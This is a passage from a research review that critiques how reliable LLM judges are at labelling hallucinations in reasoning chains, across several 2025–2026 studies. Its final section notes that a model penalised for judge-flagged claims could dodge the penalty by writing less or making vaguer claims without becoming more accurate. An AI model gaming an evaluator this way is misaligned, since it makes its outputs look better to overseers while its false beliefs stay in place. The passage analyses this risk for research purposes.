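| Every sentence, TriviaQA | Judge's own knowledge | Spot checks while refining the prompts |

The 98% is the judge's precision, so it doesn't measure how many false claims the judge missed. Missed claims hardly matter for the memorisation result, which needs a good sample of false claims but not a complete one. True claims mislabelled as false would probably show the same rise, because the reward reinforces everything in the chain. Such mistakes would change the meaning of the 4.83-point rise more than its size, since it would then reflect the model learning from its own text, true or false.

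For the sentence labels, by contrast, the judge's count is the finding. The judge marked 44% to 55% of sentences as hallucinated on QuALITY and 27% to 46% on TriviaQA. Atmakuru and Goyal took 200 chains per model from those that had supplied the false claims for the main experiment. If every sampled chain therefore contained at least one false claim, this selection sets a minimum rate. Qwen3-4B's 200 QuALITY chains had only 408 sentences in total, so one false sentence in each would give 49%, and the reported rate is 50%. For the other five models, the minimum is 35% to 42%, which is still most of the reported rate.

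TriviaQA chains are longer, with a floor of only 8% to 11%, so this selection explains much less there. But the judge labeled those chains without an article or a web search. The sample also leaves out questions that a model always answered correctly, on which it probably made fewer false claims. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the share of false sentences in ordinary use.

### Whether a retracted claim should count

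In one TriviaQA chain of thought about Niagara Falls, a model names the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls as the two largest, then writes "No wait" and replaces Bridal Veil with the American Falls. The final answer, Goat Island, is correct.

Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorised retracted claims about as strongly as kept ones. The average score was 3.8 points for retracted claims and 3.9 for kept ones, and no model had a gap above 0.18. Mislabelling could have hidden only a small difference. If 13% of the "retracted" claims were really kept and 9% of the "kept" ones were really retracted, the measured gap would be 1 − 0.13 − 0.09 = 78% of the true gap, so the true gap would still be only about 0.1 points.

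The best argument for marking claims that the reasoning later retracts, at least when the marks will guide training, is that a model that has learned such a claim may later repeat it without the retraction. The case against marking them is that a reader who finishes the chain isn't misled, and that these models solve hard problems by proposing ideas and rejecting some of them. Counting retracted claims in a hallucination rate also makes a model that corrects its mistakes look no better than one that doesn't.

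A judge doesn't have to settle this if it marks the claim and records the retraction separately. The judge prompt in *ExComm* (2026) does something close to that. *ExComm* describes a system where several AI agents work on the same problem in parallel while a checker looks for conflicts between their intermediate results. To evaluate it, the researchers gave judge models the problem, a reference solution and one agent's log. For each factual error, the judge returns a description, the step where the error occurred, and the step where the agent corrected it, or "N/A". If the jar chain's "6 jars each" were followed by "No, wait, 8", the judge would return 1 for the error step and 2 for the correction step.

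With these labels, the researchers computed the share of errors that agents corrected before answering. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, this share was 18.5% when the agents worked independently and 38.7% with the new system. For Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 47.8% to 61.8%. Each figure is an average across three judges: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which was also one of the models tested.

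The recovery rate partly measures accuracy, because the prompt requires at least one uncorrected error whenever the final answer is wrong. It seems to measure something else too. When the researchers added a component that steers agents towards different approaches, recovery on one set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.6%, while accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 72.5%. Accuracy here is a majority vote of four agents, so single agents may have improved more. *ExComm* supports this use of judges by citing the high agreement with people that proprietary models such as o1-mini reached on ProcessBench, but its own three judges are different models, and ProcessBench has no labels for recovery.

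The judges also compared each error with the logs of the other three agents. At least one other agent had made a different claim on the same point for 71.5% of errors in competition mathematics and 67.0% in general assistant tasks. All four agents made the same error in only 5.6% and 13.6% of cases, respectively. During this comparison, the judges could decide that a marked error was not an error and remove it from the count. This removes some false alarms with little extra work, but it can't restore errors that the judges missed the first time.

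### Hallucination as a running state

Recording when a model corrects a claim doesn't show whether the later reasoning has recovered. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Claude 4.5 give every sentence two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point is under the influence of such a claim. On a version of the jar chain with a correction, the labels would be:

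| Sentence | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|
| "12 crates with 6 jars each" | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "12 × 6 = 72" | Fine | Hallucinated |
| "No, wait, 8 jars each, so 96" | Fine | Fine |

Labeling both steps and prefixes accounts for inherited errors as well as retractions. The reported rate also depends heavily on what the judge is asked. Claude marked 39% of steps but 59% of prefixes for Llama-3.1-8B, and 14% of steps but 28% of prefixes for a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1.

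Lu and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict both labels from the reasoning model's internal signals. They treat the step score as noisy evidence about a hidden state and the prefix score as an estimate of that state. To keep the two in line, training adds a penalty for each step, where *s* is the step score and *p* the prefix score:

penalty = max(0, *s* − *p*)² × *s*²

If *s* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.2, the penalty is 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.40. With the two scores swapped, it is zero.

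In the chains that the researchers examined closely, the prefix score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. They attribute this to how hallucination develops, but it may partly result from the penalty, which raises the prefix score when it is too low and never lowers it when it is too high. The labels can still lower the score, but the researchers filtered the labeled data by removing chains that broke their rules about how the state may change. The removed chains included cases of "severe logical epiphany", which presumably means a sudden jump from bad reasoning to a right answer, and some of these may have been real recoveries.

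The step classifier found a larger share of the errors late in a chain but was less accurate there. For Llama-3.1-8B, it found roughly a third of the hallucinations that Claude had marked in the first third of a chain and more than 80% of those in the last third, while its accuracy fell from about 89% to 74%. Lu and colleagues suggest that early errors are rarer and leave weaker evidence, and that new errors become harder to tell from sound steps as the context grows. Claude may also judge late steps more harshly, as GPT-5-mini did on human-labelled mathematics, in which case the labels would explain part of the pattern. The final answer also guided Claude's annotation, so the labels aren't independent evidence that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. Human experts reviewed a sample of the labels, but this kind of review is better at catching isolated mistakes than a consistent bias.

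### Clinical reasoning and one-sided validation

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with clinical text, and 82 of the models did worse when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. To find out why, they used o3 to judge the reasoning of four models on three tasks, one predicting deaths and two diagnosing diseases from hospital records.

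The judge saw the record, the correct answer and the responses in random order without the models' names. It gave each whole response a yes or no for hallucination, omission and incompleteness, with a short reason citing evidence. It marked no spans. These are the shares of responses with each problem, in percent:

| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Relative change in score with reasoning, all tasks |
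|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −6.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −7.6 |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5 | 87.8 | 96.8 | −9.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that hallucination and omission are the main ways the reasoning fails. The table supports this only for hallucination. Omission was rare in three of the models. It was common in the fourth, a medical model, but incompleteness was more common. The labels also don't explain the drop in performance very well. GPT-4o had by far the fewest flagged hallucinations but lost more accuracy from reasoning than Qwen or Llama did. The comparison is loose because the last column covers all 87 tasks, but if there were a clear link between hallucination and lost accuracy, the table should show some sign of it.

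The prompt also defines hallucination very broadly. A response is clean only if every relevant claim is both grounded in the record and medically sound. Read literally, this definition makes a correct textbook fact a hallucination if the record doesn't mention it, and diagnosis needs many such facts.

A clinical expert checked the judge on 200 cases and agreed with 97.2% of its hallucination flags, 97.8% of its omission flags and all of its incompleteness flags. The smallest counts that fit the first two figures are 35 of 36 and 45 of 46, about as many flags as expected from the table for 200 responses. That leaves about 164 responses without a hallucination flag, and the reported figures don't measure how many of them contained hallucinations the judge missed. If 16 of those responses contained a hallucination, the judge would have found 35 of 51, or 69%, and its agreement rate would still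 be 97.2%. The researchers take these figures as evidence that the judge is reliable, but they are good evidence only that its flags are reliable. The expert's notes also give useful detail about the errors, such as chains that treat a patient's past illness as a current one.

### Dropping labels that the judge can't apply

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) did more to check which labels could be trusted. It studies how reasoning leads to socially biased answers, using questions about people from different groups. The right answer is often that the question can't be determined from the text. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, marks whole chains for behaviours such as overthinking, which means repeatedly doubting and revisiting the same options.

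Two people refined the definitions on 12 chains and then labelled 100 more independently. The researchers compared the judge's labels with theirs:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge about social groups | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Unsupported assumption about a group | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Reflection on the question's purpose | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Acknowledgement of possible bias | 0.84 | 0.46 |
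| Outside knowledge about the topic | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Unresolved reasoning | 0.77 | 0.07 |

They dropped the last two behaviours before applying the judge to about 251,000 chains. Accuracy alone is a poor test of the judge. For "unresolved reasoning", the judge was right 77% of the time, but its agreement with people was barely above chance.

These results are discouraging for using a judge to find hallucinations. Two of the judge's three worst scores are for "missing logic", the label closest to an invalid step, and "outside knowledge about the topic", the label closest to an unsupported claim. The scores may also be slightly too high, because they cover the full set of human labels, including the chains the researchers used to choose the judge and its prompt.

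Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer, while unsupported assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor on their own. The judge was about equally good at both labels, so label noise probably doesn't explain the difference. Outside knowledge about the topic wasn't significant on its own either, but the judge's kappa for that label was 0.30, so label noise could easily have hidden a real effect.

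### A judge in production

*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a judge that Datadog, a monitoring software company, built into its product for watching AI applications. The judge checks answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents, not chains of thought, and it assumes that the documents are correct.

The judge lists every disagreement between the answer and the documents, quoting from both, and the interface highlights the quotations. The judge labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and customers choose whether to flag both or only contradictions. A third label, "agreement", lets the judge withdraw a finding after writing out the evidence. This addresses a fault that Bar-Shalom and colleagues found in their own span labels, where the program kept spans that the judge had withdrawn in its explanation.

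The method uses two model calls. In the first, the judge reasons and writes its findings in free text. It is instructed to criticise itself and consider other readings. In the second, a smaller model converts the result to a fixed format. Ordinary code then makes the final decision. The judge's prompt calls the documents "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" so that the judge treats the documents as the authority. Biswas and Vernier don't test this wording separately.

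### Judge flags as a training penalty

If rewarding a chain teaches a model its false claims, developers could try penalising the passages that a judge flags. Atmakuru and Goyal found some indirect evidence that this might work. After training on chains with wrong answers, models became 4 to 21 points more likely to choose "none of the above" over the chains' false claims. After training on chains with right answers, they became an average of 7 points less likely to do so. But the experiment penalised whole chains for their wrong answers, not passages chosen by a judge. A more general restraint, keeping the model close to its starting point, lowered the memorisation score on QuALITY by only half a point.

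Atmakuru and Goyal expect practical problems with penalizing individual claims. Someone has to decide what counts as one claim, and longer chains take more work to check. Retractions are the harder problem, because penalizing every false statement might also stop a model from exploring ideas it would later reject.

Most of GPT-5-mini's flags on human-labelled mathematics were false alarms, and it flagged late and long steps most often. A training penalty based on such flags would fall mostly on sound reasoning, and the model being trained could reduce the penalty by writing less.

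A model could also avoid the penalty without becoming more accurate. Atmakuru and Goyal's web-search prompt counts vague claims as true, which is sensible for collecting clear falsehoods but would reward vagueness in training. A model that writes "3,000 metres tall" about Mount Everest could switch to "very tall", or leave out the height, and still give the wrong figure when asked for it. Fewer flags after training would therefore be weak evidence of fewer false beliefs. The multiple-choice test would be a better check because it measures knowledge of the fact directly and doesn't depend on which claims the model writes.

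Ramineni and colleagues used judge flags without training on them. They had a model write eight chains for each question, discarded those that the judge flagged as likely to lead to a biased answer, and took a majority vote of the rest. For Llama-3-8B, this cut biased answers from 12.4% to 7.4% compared with a vote of all eight, and raised accuracy from 72.6% to 77.3%. The gains were smaller for models that were already accurate. Filtering requires generating and judging eight chains per question, but it doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that the judge will pass.
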